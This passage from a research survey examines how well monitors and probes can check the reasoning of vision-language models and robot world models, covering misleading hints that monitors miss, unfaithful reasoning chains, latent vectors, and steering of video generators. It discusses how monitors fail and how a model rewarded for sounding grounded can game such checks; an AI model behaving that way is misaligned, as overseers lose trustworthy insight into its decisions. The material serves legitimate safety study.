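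Monitoring a model's written reasoning is also difficult. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on mathematics problems shown entirely in an image, with a misleading typed hint added, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had given B as the answer. The study used only problems that the model usually solved without a hint. Most of the hints made models more likely to choose the wrong answer.

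The researchers then gave the chains to two versions of a monitor. The first was told that a hint might have been present and had to decide whether it had influenced the reasoning. The second had to decide whether the model had relied mainly on text or on the image. With models trained for long reasoning, the first version often succeeded by looking for mentions of the hint, while the second struggled because the long chains worked the hint into what looked like an analysis of the diagram. The second version did better with models that had no such training, because their shorter chains more visibly contradicted the image.

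This is a problem for monitoring in practice, because a deployed monitor isn't told in advance which misleading cue to look for, and developers mostly monitor models trained for long reasoning. A stronger monitor may not be enough, since GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same as the original monitor on the part of the second task where the researchers tried it. In a separate analysis of 18 models, they found that models often favoured their final answer before or within the first few steps, and later steps mostly reinforced it.

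### Misdescribing the picture, or not using the description

A reasoning chain can go wrong because it misdescribes the image, or because it describes the image correctly but its later steps don't use the description. Checking each statement against the image catches only misdescriptions.

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, built such a check. A judge model first describes the image in detail. It then splits the chain into steps, labels each as perception (a claim about the image) or reasoning, and decides whether each perception step matches the image. The result is

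unfaithful perception rate = unfaithful perception steps / all perception steps

The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, agreed closely with two human annotators on which steps were perception (a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect) and less closely on whether those steps were faithful (0.69). It is therefore useful for comparing models but less dependable on a single disputed step.

Uppaal and colleagues also used a detector to find unfaithful steps while a model was reasoning, and had the model rewrite them. On MMVP, a test of visual perception, this cut ThinkLite-VL's unfaithful rate from 8.4% to 1.7% and raised its accuracy from 35.0% to 39.7%. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged the steps to rewrite and Claude 4 Sonnet counted the errors that remained, so both may miss the same errors. With a Qwen model as the detector, the unfaithful rate fell almost as far, to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to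 32.0%, so reducing unfaithful steps doesn't always improve the answers.

*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 3,000 pairs of nearly identical pictures, in which an object had changed colour, moved or disappeared. One measure was how often a model contradicted itself when asked separately whether the two pictures were the same and whether they were different. As the changes became harder to spot, GPT-4o's contradiction rate rose from 5.0% to 22.8%, and Claude 4.5 Haiku's from 16.5% to 37.5%. Lv and colleagues suggest that uncertain models fall back on guessing or on habits learned from text. But InternVL2.5-8B's rate fell from 32.5% to 12.5%. A model that misses every change will consistently answer "same", so a low contradiction rate can also result from poor vision.

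On image pairs with two to five changes, GLM-4.5V detected a difference 92.5% of the time, but scored only 58.3% on whether its reasoning matched the visual evidence. Lv and colleagues call this gap "seeing but lying". However, detecting that two pictures differ is far easier than saying how, and GLM-4.5V identified only 57.2% of the kinds of object that had changed. It may not have detected the rest, which would be a simpler explanation for much of the gap.

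They also compared attention maps with the generated text. In some cases the model paid little attention to the changed region. In others it attended to the right region but still described the change incorrectly, which they interpret as a separation between perception and reasoning. But attention only shows where a model gathers information, so the model could attend to the right region and still misperceive it.

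*Faithful-MR1* (2026) separates the two failures more cleanly. Gemini-3-Flash listed the visual facts needed for geometry problems whose text had moved into the image. It then checked whether each response stated a fact correctly, and whether the derivation relied on that fact without contradicting it. In one response, the model Vision-SR1 correctly gave an angle as 55° and then calculated with 125°. The table shows the results in percent; the fourth column is the product of the two before it:

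| Model | Facts stated correctly | Share of those used | Stated and used | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2 | 63.3 | 41.3 | 26.5 |
| Vision-R1 | 70.2 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 41.4 |
| Vision-SR1 | 74.6 | 49.4 | 36.9 | 41.8 |
| VPPO | 65.1 | 62.9 | 40.9 | 41.9 |
| Faithful-MR1 | 61.3 | 66.7 | 40.9 | 45.1 |

All the other models in the table come from further training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Vision-SR1 stated the most facts but contradicted or didn't use about half of them, so training a model to describe pictures well doesn't ensure that it uses the descriptions. The table only weakly supports the paper's link between higher use and higher accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and VPPO have almost identical figures for stating and using facts, yet their accuracy differs by more than 15 points. The check also looks for use only in the written derivation, so it would count the facts as used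 even if the model settled on its answer first and wrote a consistent derivation afterwards.

### Pictures or vectors

The argument for having models reason in pictures rather than vectors is that people can inspect pictures without special tools. If a model draws a map with a wall in the wrong place, a reviewer can point to the mistake. A reviewer can't find such a mistake by looking at a vector of thousands of numbers, and every method of translating the vector into words introduces its own errors.

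An intermediate image may look sensible but have had no influence on the answer. *Chain-of-Image Generation* (2025), which concerns models that build up an image in stages, therefore requires each step of a monitorable process to be readable and to affect the final result. The paper makes the steps readable by adding one visual concept at a time. A readable image that doesn't affect the result may do more harm than an unreadable vector, because reviewers are more likely to trust it.

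Existing vector methods mostly fail the second requirement as well. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) tested four models by replacing their vectors with zeros, random noise or vectors from an unrelated picture, or by skipping them. In every model, at least one of these changes left accuracy about the same. On VisCoT, a set of questions about image details, LVR scored 73% with its own vectors and 78% without any. Some changes did lower accuracy. Zeros cut one version of Monet from 76% to 41%, but skipping the vectors gave 78%, so the zeros probably disrupted the model rather than removing information it needed.

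Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, reached a similar result by giving Monet the same vector at every step of every problem. Its accuracy rose by 0.5 points on one benchmark and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 on two others. They also wrote 30 new questions about the image regions that the vectors should have represented. Monet scored 76.7% on these questions with the original picture, but did worse than guessing from the text of the question when the vectors were its only visual input.

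The training data explain much of this. The vectors usually stood for crops of a picture the model already had, so the model could learn to ignore the vectors. When Viveiros and colleagues hid the relevant region from the input picture and left it only in the vectors, a retrained model scored 75% with the correct vectors and 59–61% with replacement vectors.

They also built a puzzle in which the model had to work out how one Tetris-like shape had been rotated and apply the same rotation to another. Accuracy was 86% with vectors computed from a picture of the rotation, but only 33% with vectors the model generated itself. Guessing would give 25%. The vectors the model generated were nearly identical across problems, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

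A text monitor therefore probably misses little of the reasoning in these particular models. This could change, because the puzzle shows that models can learn to depend on vectors once the vectors contain something useful. For now, written reasoning also seems to work better. Li and colleagues turned the intermediate images in Monet's training data into written descriptions and trained a model on those instead. That model beat Monet by 4.0 and 4.9 points on two benchmarks, and anyone can read its intermediate steps.

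### What training for visual grounding leaves unmeasured

Liu and colleagues blame the poor crops on training that rewards a model for producing a crop, whatever it shows. They changed the reward to

answer reward + format reward + α × sufficiency × minimality

Sufficiency is 1 if another model can answer correctly from the crops alone and 0 otherwise. Minimality is higher when the crops use fewer visual tokens than the average attempt at the same question. Without the minimality score, the model learned to crop very large regions, sometimes the whole picture.

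On V* Bench, the retrained model's crops were enough for a correct answer 76% of the time, compared with 41% for Pixel-Reasoner. Yet wrong crops lowered its accuracy by only 3.66 points, while wrong words lowered it by 17.80. The training gave reviewers much better evidence to examine, but only slightly increased the measured influence of that evidence on the answer.

*Faithful-MR1* trains a model's attention directly. The model first learns to produce a special marker whose attention falls mostly on regions that Gemini-3-Flash has annotated as relevant. Reinforcement learning then compares the model's predictions with and without those regions to find the words that depend on them. A correct answer gets an extra reward if attention to the image is at least twice as strong at those words as elsewhere. Average accuracy across seven benchmarks was 51.3%, compared with 47.9% for ordinary reinforcement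 learning. Hiding a region tests causally whether the model's predictions depend on it, but the reward depends on attention, and a model could attend to the right region without using the information in it.

Lv and colleagues propose SAGE, a method that needs no training. It strengthens attention to visual tokens and favours words whose probability drops when the important regions are covered. On their own benchmark, it raised the reasoning score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 29.5 to 33.7.

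*Genesis* (2026) uses a rubric to reward the visual and logical steps in the reasoning chain. This could teach better reasoning, but Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding the chain directly may make it a less accurate record of how the model reaches its decisions. A model rewarded for sounding grounded in the image can learn to do so without basing its decisions on the image, and it would still score higher on a check that compares its sentences with the image. Changing the relevant detail in the image would help expose this.

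*Monitorability Is Trainable* instead rewards how well the reasoning chain lets a reader predict the model's behaviour. This improved monitorability across several settings, including in models where it had already degraded. It is still unknown whether the gains survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.

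## What a world model computes, and what each design leaves visible

A robot that plans with a world model may not write a chain of thought. It compares the predicted outcomes of different movements, and in many designs those predictions are vectors. How much an overseer can check depends on which parts of a prediction the system outputs as pictures, scores or actions.

### The prediction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, give a definition broad enough for all the designs below. In a slightly shortened form, it has two parts:

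z_t = e(h_t)

p(z_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t | z_t, a_t)

A robot rolling down a corridor towards a box on the floor chooses an action at each time step t. Its observation o_t is the current camera image, and its action a_t might be "half a metre forward". The history h_t contains every image so far and every earlier action. The robot needs the history because a trolley may now hide a box that was in view two seconds ago. The encoder e compresses the history into the latent state z_t, a vector that summarises the situation.

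The second line is the prediction. The vertical bar means "given", so for each latent state and action, p assigns probabilities to the next latent state z_{t+1}, the next image o_{t+1} and the reward r_t. Many models predict only some of these, and some give a single prediction instead of probabilities. Wang and colleagues' full version also predicts whether the task ends and a safety cost, such as one for hitting the box.

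To look further ahead, the model applies the next action to the latent state it has just predicted. For "forward, forward, left", this gives a three-step rollout. The rollout starts from z_t, which may not match the real corridor. If the encoder has left the hidden box out of z_t, the rollout for "forward" shows a clear path, and the robot may choose that action.

### World models and world knowledge

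Wang and colleagues require a world model to predict the consequences of particular actions, and those predictions must serve a purpose such as choosing actions, training a system or testing one. People sometimes also use the term for a language model's broad knowledge of the world, which lets it complete "if the robot hits the glass, the glass will" with "break". Wang and colleagues don't consider that ability enough on its own.

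*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026) counts systems that simulate websites or social situations in text as world models. A language model acts as a world model when it predicts which page each link will open so that an agent can choose a link, but not when it answers a quiz question about glass. A video generator that continues a clip realistically still lacks a property the paper requires, intervention sensitivity, if its continuation stays the same whatever the robot does.

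In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Jack Parker-Holder of Google says that many companies are building very different things under the name "world model".

### Five designs

The Dreamer models, the best-known latent state-space models, compress camera images into a latent state, then predict the reward and how each action changes that state. During training, a decoder learns to rebuild the image from the latent state. An observer can therefore read the predicted reward at every step and decode the latent state into an image. The latent state itself is harder to read than a visual token in an adapter model, because training on captions has not pushed it towards words.

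MuZero, from Google DeepMind, predicts only reward, value (the total reward expected from a state onwards) and which actions look promising, because its search needs nothing else. It does not predict images. If a robot used such a model, an observer could find that the left-hand route had a value of 8 and the right-hand route a value of 6, but the output would not describe what was expected to happen on either route.

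Joint-embedding prediction also works without pictures, but it learns from video instead of rewards. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, hid patches of video clips and trained a network to predict the vectors that an encoder would compute for the missing patches:

loss = ‖predicted vectors − vectors of the hidden patches‖₁

The bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. An encoder that gave every video the same vector would make this loss zero but would be useless. To prevent that, the target vectors come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which the loss does not train directly. Predicting vectors instead of pixels lets the model ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

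After training on more than a million hours of video, the model could fill in missing patches but had learned nothing about the effects of a robot's actions. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm. For each frame, the encoder produces a 16 × 16 grid of vectors, each with 1,408 numbers, or about 360,000 in total. An action is only seven numbers, which give the change in the hand's position, orientation and grip. The predictor uses the grid and the action to compute the grid for the next frame.

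A person sets the task with a photograph of the desired result. For a series of T actions, the planner computes

distance = ‖predicted grid after T actions − grid of the goal photograph‖₁

The planner tries many random series of actions, keeps those that end closest to the goal, samples new ones around them and repeats. The arm carries out the first action, a movement of at most about 13 centimetres, and then the planner starts again from a new camera image.

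An observer can check the goal photograph, each series of actions and the one distance calculated for it. But the distance combines 360,000 differences, so it doesn't show whether the remaining error comes from a hand slightly out of place or a cup that has fallen over. The formula also compares only the end of the rollout with the goal, so anything that happens on the way counts only if it affects the final grid.

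V-JEPA 2 predicts a single grid, which can't list alternative outcomes with their odds, such as a person ahead stepping left or right. It is trained by deterministic regression, as was the original V-JEPA according to *VJEPA* (2026), which proposes a probabilistic version. Not generating images may still make a model better at control. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports one study's finding that learning to predict, rather than to rebuild images, is what makes the latent states of video world models informative about actions.

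Generators of interactive video, such as Google DeepMind's Genie models, look like the most transparent design because they output a picture that changes as the user moves, and an observer can watch everything the user would see. The 2025 version, Genie 3, generated one frame at a time, taking into account up to a minute of what came before (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*).

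An ordinary video game runs on an engine that keeps a list of objects with their positions and speeds, so a developer can look up where a ball is. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, a researcher explains that Genie simulates all of this itself, with no engine running in the background. Developers therefore have no such list to check. While a trolley hides a box in a Genie world, the frames don't show the box, and only the network's activations could show whether the model still represents it.

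The last design predicts the future and the action together. Many of these world-action models start from a pretrained video generator. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) instead keeps a predictive video encoder fixed, and trains one part to predict what comes next and another to choose the robot's movements. An observer can use the predicted future to explain the action, but Wang and colleagues warn that the shared representation can make both wrong in the same way. If the representation has lost the box, the robot drives forward and the prediction shows an empty floor. An observer could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation. The agreement also doesn't prove that the robot moved because of the prediction.

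### Three uses

The same world model can affect decisions in different ways, which leave different evidence to inspect. When a robot plans with a model, as the V-JEPA 2 arm does, engineers can record every rollout the planner evaluated, including those it rejected. They can then check whether a bad action came from a wrong prediction or from a bad choice among correct predictions.

A developer can also use the world model to train a policy, the network that picks actions. Dreamer, for example, trains its policy on imagined rollouts instead of in a real corridor. After training, the policy may run on its own. Mistakes in the imagined corridors can still affect its behaviour, but there are no longer any rollouts to examine when it acts.

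When used for evaluation, a world model generates situations for another system or predicts the outcomes of that system's actions, but issues no actions itself. According to Wang and colleagues, the value of such a test depends on whether the model is independent enough of the system it tests and covers the conditions that system will meet. If a robot and the world model testing it both learned from recordings of empty corridors, the robot can pass every test without meeting an obstacle.

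### One latent state for two corridors

Even a model that predicts rewards perfectly can leave out a hazard. Suppose a delivery robot earns reward only for deliveries, and slightly less for late ones. It earns 10 points if it takes a short corridor and 9 if it takes a detour. On one trip in 20, someone has left an open bottle of solvent at the edge of the short corridor. The robot would knock the bottle over in passing but still deliver the parcel on time and earn 10 points.

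Every plan earns the same reward with or without the bottle. Distinguishing the two situations therefore doesn't improve the predictions of a model trained only to predict reward. The model may give them the same latent state, or it may separate them by accident, since nothing forces it to merge them. Wang and colleagues distinguish task sufficiency from safety sufficiency. The merged latent state is sufficient for the task, because it contains what the model needs to predict reward, but not for safety, because the two corridors call for different actions.

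Adding a penalty to the planner later doesn't repair this. Say the developer decides that a spill costs 15 points, and the planner estimates the risk correctly from whatever the latent state contains:

| Latent state | Short corridor | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| shows that there is no bottle | 10 | 9 | short corridor |
| shows the bottle | 10 − 15 = −5 | 9 | detour |
| is the same in both cases | 10 − 15/20 = 9.25 | 9 | short corridor |

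With the merged state, the robot takes the short corridor every time and knocks over every bottle. If the developer raises the penalty above 20 points, the robot takes the detour every time, including the 19 trips out of 20 when the corridor is safe. No penalty produces the right choice in both situations, because the robot's calculation starts from the same vector in both.

Training the model to predict the safety cost, as Wang and colleagues' full formula allows, would push the encoder to represent the two corridors differently. That helps with spills if the developer has anticipated them and the training data contain some. Training the model to reconstruct images is a more general remedy, since the bottle is part of the picture, but a weak one. In a 256 × 256 pixel image, a 10 × 20 pixel bottle covers 0.3% of the area, so missing it hardly affects the loss. Wang and colleagues also describe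 studies in which world models used capacity on predictable backgrounds that were irrelevant to the task.

How often this happens in working robots is unknown. Most of the experiments behind the idea measured lost reward. Wang and colleagues say that a visual distraction that lowers reward isn't automatically a safety problem, and that a detail irrelevant to reward may still matter for safety.

### Looking at a decoded picture

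An engineer might hope to catch the missing bottle by decoding the latent state into a picture. If the two corridors share one latent state, however, the decoder receives the same input for both. A decoder trained to minimise squared error does best by producing the average of the images that go with that input. If the floor has a brightness of 0.8 and the bottle 0.2, the average where the bottle might stand is

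0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77

which looks like clean floor. A generative decoder, which produces one realistic image at a time, would do something more misleading. About one picture in 20 would contain a perfectly sharp bottle, whether or not there was a bottle in the corridor.

A decoder can also omit information that the latent state contains. Small objects contribute as little to the decoder's training loss as they do to the encoder's, so the decoder may show bare floor where a probe could find a bottle. If the decoder was trained on latent states computed from real images, the predicted states in a rollout may drift away from its training data. The decoder will probably still produce a believable corridor, because it was trained to draw corridors.

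*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) takes a more favourable view of reconstruction. It agrees that pixel-perfect images shouldn't be a world model's ultimate goal, but considers reconstruction quality a good way to trace what a compressed representation has lost. This is reasonable, though reconstruction gives stronger evidence of what the representation has kept. If the decoded pictures of new corridors show the bottle whenever it is there and never when it isn't, the latent state must contain information about it. A bottle missing from the pictures is much weaker evidence that this information was lost, because the decoder may have failed to render it.

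Even if the decoder always drew the bottle, its pictures would not show whether the bottle affects the plan, because the planner never receives them. With a decoder, as with a probe, the only way to find out is to alter the latent state and watch the robot's route.

### What the large laboratories have built

Google announced Genie 4 in October 2026. It is the company's first real-time world model to generate sound, and at first only selected testers could use it (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). On 18 November, Google announced access for Google AI Ultra subscribers (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). A day later, it offered developers interactive 720p worlds through the Gemini API (Google, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*).

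Genie 4 works with several Gemini models. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, Gemini Omni keeps the simulation's appearance and behaviour realistic, while other Gemini models interpret the user's prompts, plan events and help keep the world coherent. In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon wrote a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 received the steps as captions while it generated the video.

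An observer can compare the captions with the video, but the captions also make errors harder to trace. If the simulated robot spills a liquid, the plan may have left out a step, or Genie may have rendered a correct step badly. A successful simulation is ambiguous too. The video may show the robot gripping a pipette because the caption called for it, even if the arm's movements would have failed in a real laboratory. Before relying on such a simulation to test a robot, an engineer would want to supply the robot's actual motor commands and see whether bad commands lead to failures.

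Google DeepMind lists several limits. Objects and visual details can change or drift, especially in longer simulations or after several complicated edits. Interactions between several independent agents are still a research problem, real places aren't reproduced exactly, and a session supports only about a minute of continuous interaction. These limits are inconvenient for a film-maker but more serious in a safety test, where drift could remove the hazard being tested and a minute is too short for many deliveries.

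Google DeepMind tested whether Genie 4 would generate harmful or malicious content and gave it to trusted testers before the wider release. It also puts an invisible watermark, SynthID, in all the model's video and audio. These safeguards can reduce harmful content and help people recognise generated video, but they don't establish that a robot trained in a Genie world will behave safely outside it.

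Meta took nearly the opposite approach with V-JEPA 2, releasing the code and trained parameters for research and commercial use (*Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning*, 2025). Outsiders can therefore examine the model's activations. The announcement describes no release safeguards, but content filters and watermarks would have little to act on because the model outputs vectors.

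Robots controlled by V-JEPA 2 and given a series of intermediate goal photographs picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65–80% of attempts, in laboratories absent from the model's training data. These figures are rough because Assran and colleagues averaged their success rates over 10 trials. Meta acknowledged that the model predicts at a single time scale, although a job like loading a dishwasher requires planning at several. Meta also published a test that uses pairs of videos that are identical until something physically impossible happens in one of them. People spotted the impossible video almost every time, while the video models of mid-2025 did little or no better than guessing.

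Yann LeCun, the leading advocate of joint-embedding prediction and a developer of V-JEPA 2, has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to pursue this approach. *The Next Generation of World Models*, an investor's overview by Seseri, mentions his LeWorldModel alongside Nvidia's Cosmos and World Labs' Marble.

Cosmos generates video. Its technical report mentioned planning only as a future application, and Assran and colleagues at Meta knew of no attempt to control a robot with it before their own. They started from a version with 7 billion parameters that had been trained on 20 million hours of video, and trained it further on the same robot recordings they had used for V-JEPA 2. They suggest that work on video generators has focused on visual quality partly because planning by generating video takes so much computation.

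World Labs, computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, builds three-dimensional scenes with its model Marble. Explicit geometry is easier to check than a latent state, because an engineer can measure whether a robot would fit through a gap. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about OccWorld, a model for self-driving cars that predicts which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied. But such models must first detect an object, and they can miss rare or hidden ones.

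Li sorts world models by what they produce: renderers generate pixels, simulators predict how a state changes, and planners propose actions. The Shanghai team objects that these categories describe outputs, and that one internal model could produce all three. Two products could therefore both render convincing corridors even if only one of them keeps track of the bottle.

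## What has been found inside world models and robot models

Finding out whether a world model keeps track of a hidden box requires examining its activations, and several groups have now examined the activations of video and robot models. Simple probes can read a surprising amount of physical information from them. Changing that information is much harder, and the layers where a quantity is easiest to read are often not the ones that influence the output most.

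### Motion inside V-JEPA 2

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of the encoders in V-JEPA 2, which predicts vectors instead of pixels, and VideoMAE-v2, which learns by reconstructing hidden pixels. They did not study the predictor used to plan a robot arm's movements, so their results cover what the encoders extract from a finished video, not what the model forecasts for an action.

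Their first test used IntPhys, which pairs possible and impossible videos as Meta's test does. In the impossible ones, an object vanishes, a cube turns into a cone, or a trajectory suddenly reverses. At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over all patches and trained a linear probe to recognise the impossible videos. In V-JEPA 2's early layers, the probe was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. About a third of the way through the network, accuracy jumped to 85–95%. The jump came at the same relative depth in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and in the largest VideoMAE-v2, but smaller VideoMAE-v2 models had no reliable jump.

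Accuracy peaked in the middle third of the layers and then declined towards the output. A safety check that uses only the encoder's final activations would therefore miss some of the information in the middle layers.

To find out which quantities were involved, Joseph and colleagues made 392 videos of a ball rolling in a straight line, seen from above, in 8 directions at 7 speeds. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from the jump onwards. Before the jump, the network had only partial information about direction at particular places in the frame, and a probe trained on one half of the frame failed on the other. Speed can probably be read earlier because the amount of change within a patch already gives some information about it, while direction depends on which patch the ball enters next.

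A physics engine would store each object's motion once and use it for every question. Joseph and colleagues tested whether V-JEPA 2 does something similar by comparing the parts of activation space that the two kinds of probe read. At layer 8 of the large version, the direction probes covered 136 of the 1,024 dimensions. A random set of that size would capture, on average,

136 / 1,024 = 13.3%

of the space used by the plausibility probes. The direction probes captured 12.9%. The average angle between the two spaces was 69°, where 90° would mean no overlap. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network builds separate representations for separate tasks and has no shared physical variables.

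The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because an object can't vanish or change shape whichever way it is moving, so even a perfect physics engine could judge these events without using direction. A network could also detect a reversal by comparing the direction at two moments and store the result in entirely new dimensions.

The two abilities do share components. Around the jump, some attention heads gather information only from nearby patches and frames. When the researchers blocked this short-range attention there, the direction probe's R² fell from 0.97 to 0.14, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. Accuracy on impossible videos fell from 78.3% to 61.7%, while classification accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed.

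### Turning the ball takes dozens of dimensions

Methods such as steering with a refusal direction assume that a concept corresponds to one or a few directions in activation space. Representing a rolling ball's heading takes at least two numbers, because 359° and 1° are almost the same heading. Each of Joseph and colleagues' probes therefore predicted the heading's sine and cosine. Many neurons responded most strongly to one particular heading, and together their preferred headings covered the full circle. But changing the activations within the plane of that circle hardly affected the heading a probe predicted.

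The researchers then measured how widely the network spreads this information. They trained a probe, removed the dimensions it used, trained another on what was left, and continued until the probes failed, which took 25 rounds. Next they steered the network's activations on other videos so that several of these probes would all read 90°, and checked the result with a separate probe not used in the steering. This probe's readings were on average 82.9° away from 90° without steering, still more than 50° away after steering with one to five probes, and 11.9° away with twenty.

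A simplified example shows why so many were necessary. Suppose the activations hold 20 equal copies of a heading of 0°, and a later layer averages them. After someone turns k copies to 90°, the later layer reads

arctan( k / (20 − k) )

which is 3° for one copy, 18° for five and 45° for ten.

This redundancy does not hurt monitoring, since a single probe can read the heading well. It is a problem for methods that edit or erase a concept, because the copies they miss preserve the information. A sparse autoencoder would probably split the heading into many features, each covering part of the circle, and switching off the one labelled "moving left" would leave most of the others intact. Joseph and colleagues contrast this with language models, where one direction can often control even refusals. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* estimates that refusing harmful pictures involves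 at least 50 directions, so the contrast may be less sharp for models that take images.

The researchers judged the steering test only by using a probe to read the altered activations. They did not test whether V-JEPA 2 then predicted a ball rolling in the new direction, so the rest of the network may use only a few of those dozens of dimensions.

### Physics in video generators

Diffusion-based video generators often produce videos that look realistic but break basic physics. Two studies from 2026 looked at whether the models' activations represent physics more accurately than the videos do.

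Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, wanted to use videos already known to be possible or impossible, but a generator normally produces its own. They therefore ran generation backwards. In each forward step, the network computes a velocity v, which says how the compressed video Z should change:

next Z = Z + Δt · v(Z, t)

Starting from an existing video and subtracting the velocity instead of adding it approximately recovers the noise that would have produced that video. The researchers recorded the activations during this process and trained probes on them.

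The tests covered small versions of three video generators, Wan, CogVideoX and LTX. Probes on Wan detected impossible events with an average accuracy of 81%, compared with 71% for the large V-JEPA 2 under the same procedure. Probes on the compressed videos, before the diffusion network had processed them, scored 50%. The signal must therefore form inside the network, even though the network is trained only to remove noise.

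Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, looked for exact quantities in larger generators. They simulated balls that rolled, collided or flew through the air, with 200 videos of each kind, and varied the strength of gravity, which no single frame reveals. Their probes read either the tokens around the ball, which make up 1–2% of the total, or an average over all tokens. The table gives R²:

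| Quantity and tokens | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling speed, around the ball | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Rolling speed, all tokens | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Gravity, around the ball | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Gravity, all tokens | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Finding gravity in these models required knowing the ball's position, which the simulator supplied. A researcher who averaged over the whole video would have concluded that the models hardly represent gravity. With ordinary footage, someone would have to track every object first to get its position.

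A probe also needs recalibrating when the scene changes. Kneifl and colleagues tested their probes on scenes with a different floor, camera angle, object or number of balls. Without adjustment, 26 of 57 tests gave a negative R², meaning the predictions were worse than guessing the average. The readings usually still rose and fell with the true values, and only their scale and offset were wrong. Adjusting the scale and offset using ten videos from the new scene restored a median R² of about 0.9 for Wan and CogVideoX, but only 0.3 for Open-Sora. An alarm that triggers at a fixed reading could therefore fail when a robot enters a room with a different floor, even if the probe's direction still works.

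Esmati and colleagues say the physical signal is present even when a model's own videos violate the same laws. This claim goes somewhat beyond the probing results. In both studies, the probes read activations for videos from a dataset or a simulator, so they show that the network can distinguish different kinds of physics when it processes those videos. Showing that a generator represents the correct gravity while drawing a ball that falls wrongly would require probing it during that generation.

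### From readable to used

A probe can succeed on information that the model ignores. Take a layer with two numbers, where x₁ is the ball's position and x₂ is the strength of gravity, and suppose the next layer computes

output = 3x₁ + 0x₂

A probe recovers gravity perfectly from x₂, but changing x₂ doesn't affect the output. A probe can also pick up a quantity related to the one it is meant to detect. Momentum and kinetic energy had a correlation of 0.85 in Kneifl and colleagues' videos, so a probe that predicts one of them accurately doesn't show which one the network represents.

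Esmati and colleagues tested how much each layer affects a video's plausibility by adding noise to one layer at a time during generation. They used their probes to measure how implausible the video became. In Wan, plausibility was easiest to read at layer 22 of 30, but noise reduced it most when added at layers 3 to 5. CogVideoX was also most sensitive to noise in its first few layers, while LTX was most sensitive in its first and last layers.

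They suggest that early layers establish the physics and later layers make it easier to read. This is plausible, but noise in an early layer disrupts everything that follows, including shapes and textures, and the probes may have responded to that general damage. The test is therefore better evidence against choosing layers by probe accuracy alone than for any account of where the physics originates.

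Steering gives stronger evidence. Kneifl and colleagues chose 52 random starting points from which each generator produced a ball rolling left. During the first quarter of the denoising steps, they pushed the activations at one layer towards the probe's "right" direction. They compared this with a prompt saying that the ball rolls right, and with a push towards the left. The results are percentages of the 52 videos:

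| Test | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push right: ball rolls right | 45 | 35 | 31 |
| Prompt says right: ball rolls right | 30 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Push left: ball still clearly rolls left | 77 | 50 | 33 |

The pushes to the right worked better than asking in words, and no push to the left made a ball roll right. The activations that the probe reads therefore influence the motion. The balls in the last row were already rolling left, but after the push the tracking software could no longer classify many of them as doing so. The intervention apparently often disrupts the video as well as steering it.

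Steering also needed a separate vector for every token position. When the researchers added the same vector at every position, as is common with language models, the video smeared or collapsed before the ball changed course. They estimate that averaging the vectors across positions preserves only about 3% of the signal, because the ball occupies so few tokens. They don't yet have a working method for steering speed or gravity.

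### Computation spread over many steps

Joseph and colleagues left diffusion models out of their study partly because these models distribute their computation over the denoising steps. The scale of the problem is easy to work out for Wan 2.1, which has 40 layers and used 40 steps in the steering experiment:

40 layers × 40 steps = 1,600 layer computations per video

Yang and colleagues traced circuits in Gemma 3 over a single pass through 34 layers. A diffusion model makes many passes, and each step's output becomes the next step's input, so a change at step 3 may become visible only at step 30, or later steps may undo it. A language model also makes many passes, but each one produces a word that a person can read, while each diffusion step produces a slightly less noisy version of the whole video.

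The same quantity can also become readable at different stages of denoising in different models. Probes could read most quantities in Wan and CogVideoX while the video was still mostly noise, but in Open-Sora only from around the middle of denoising. Testing only one early step would therefore give opposite results for models that score similarly later.

The number of steps used to recover the activations also affects the result. Esmati and colleagues' probe scored 82% when they ran Wan backwards in 100 steps and 57% when they used 20, although the noise recovered in 20 steps still regenerated nearly the same video. They infer that the physical signal depends on following the model's path closely, and they criticise the simpler method of mixing random noise into an existing video. Kneifl and colleagues used that simpler method and still read speed and gravity accurately. The disagreement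 is unresolved because the studies tested different quantities in different versions of the models.

### Good predictions without the right law

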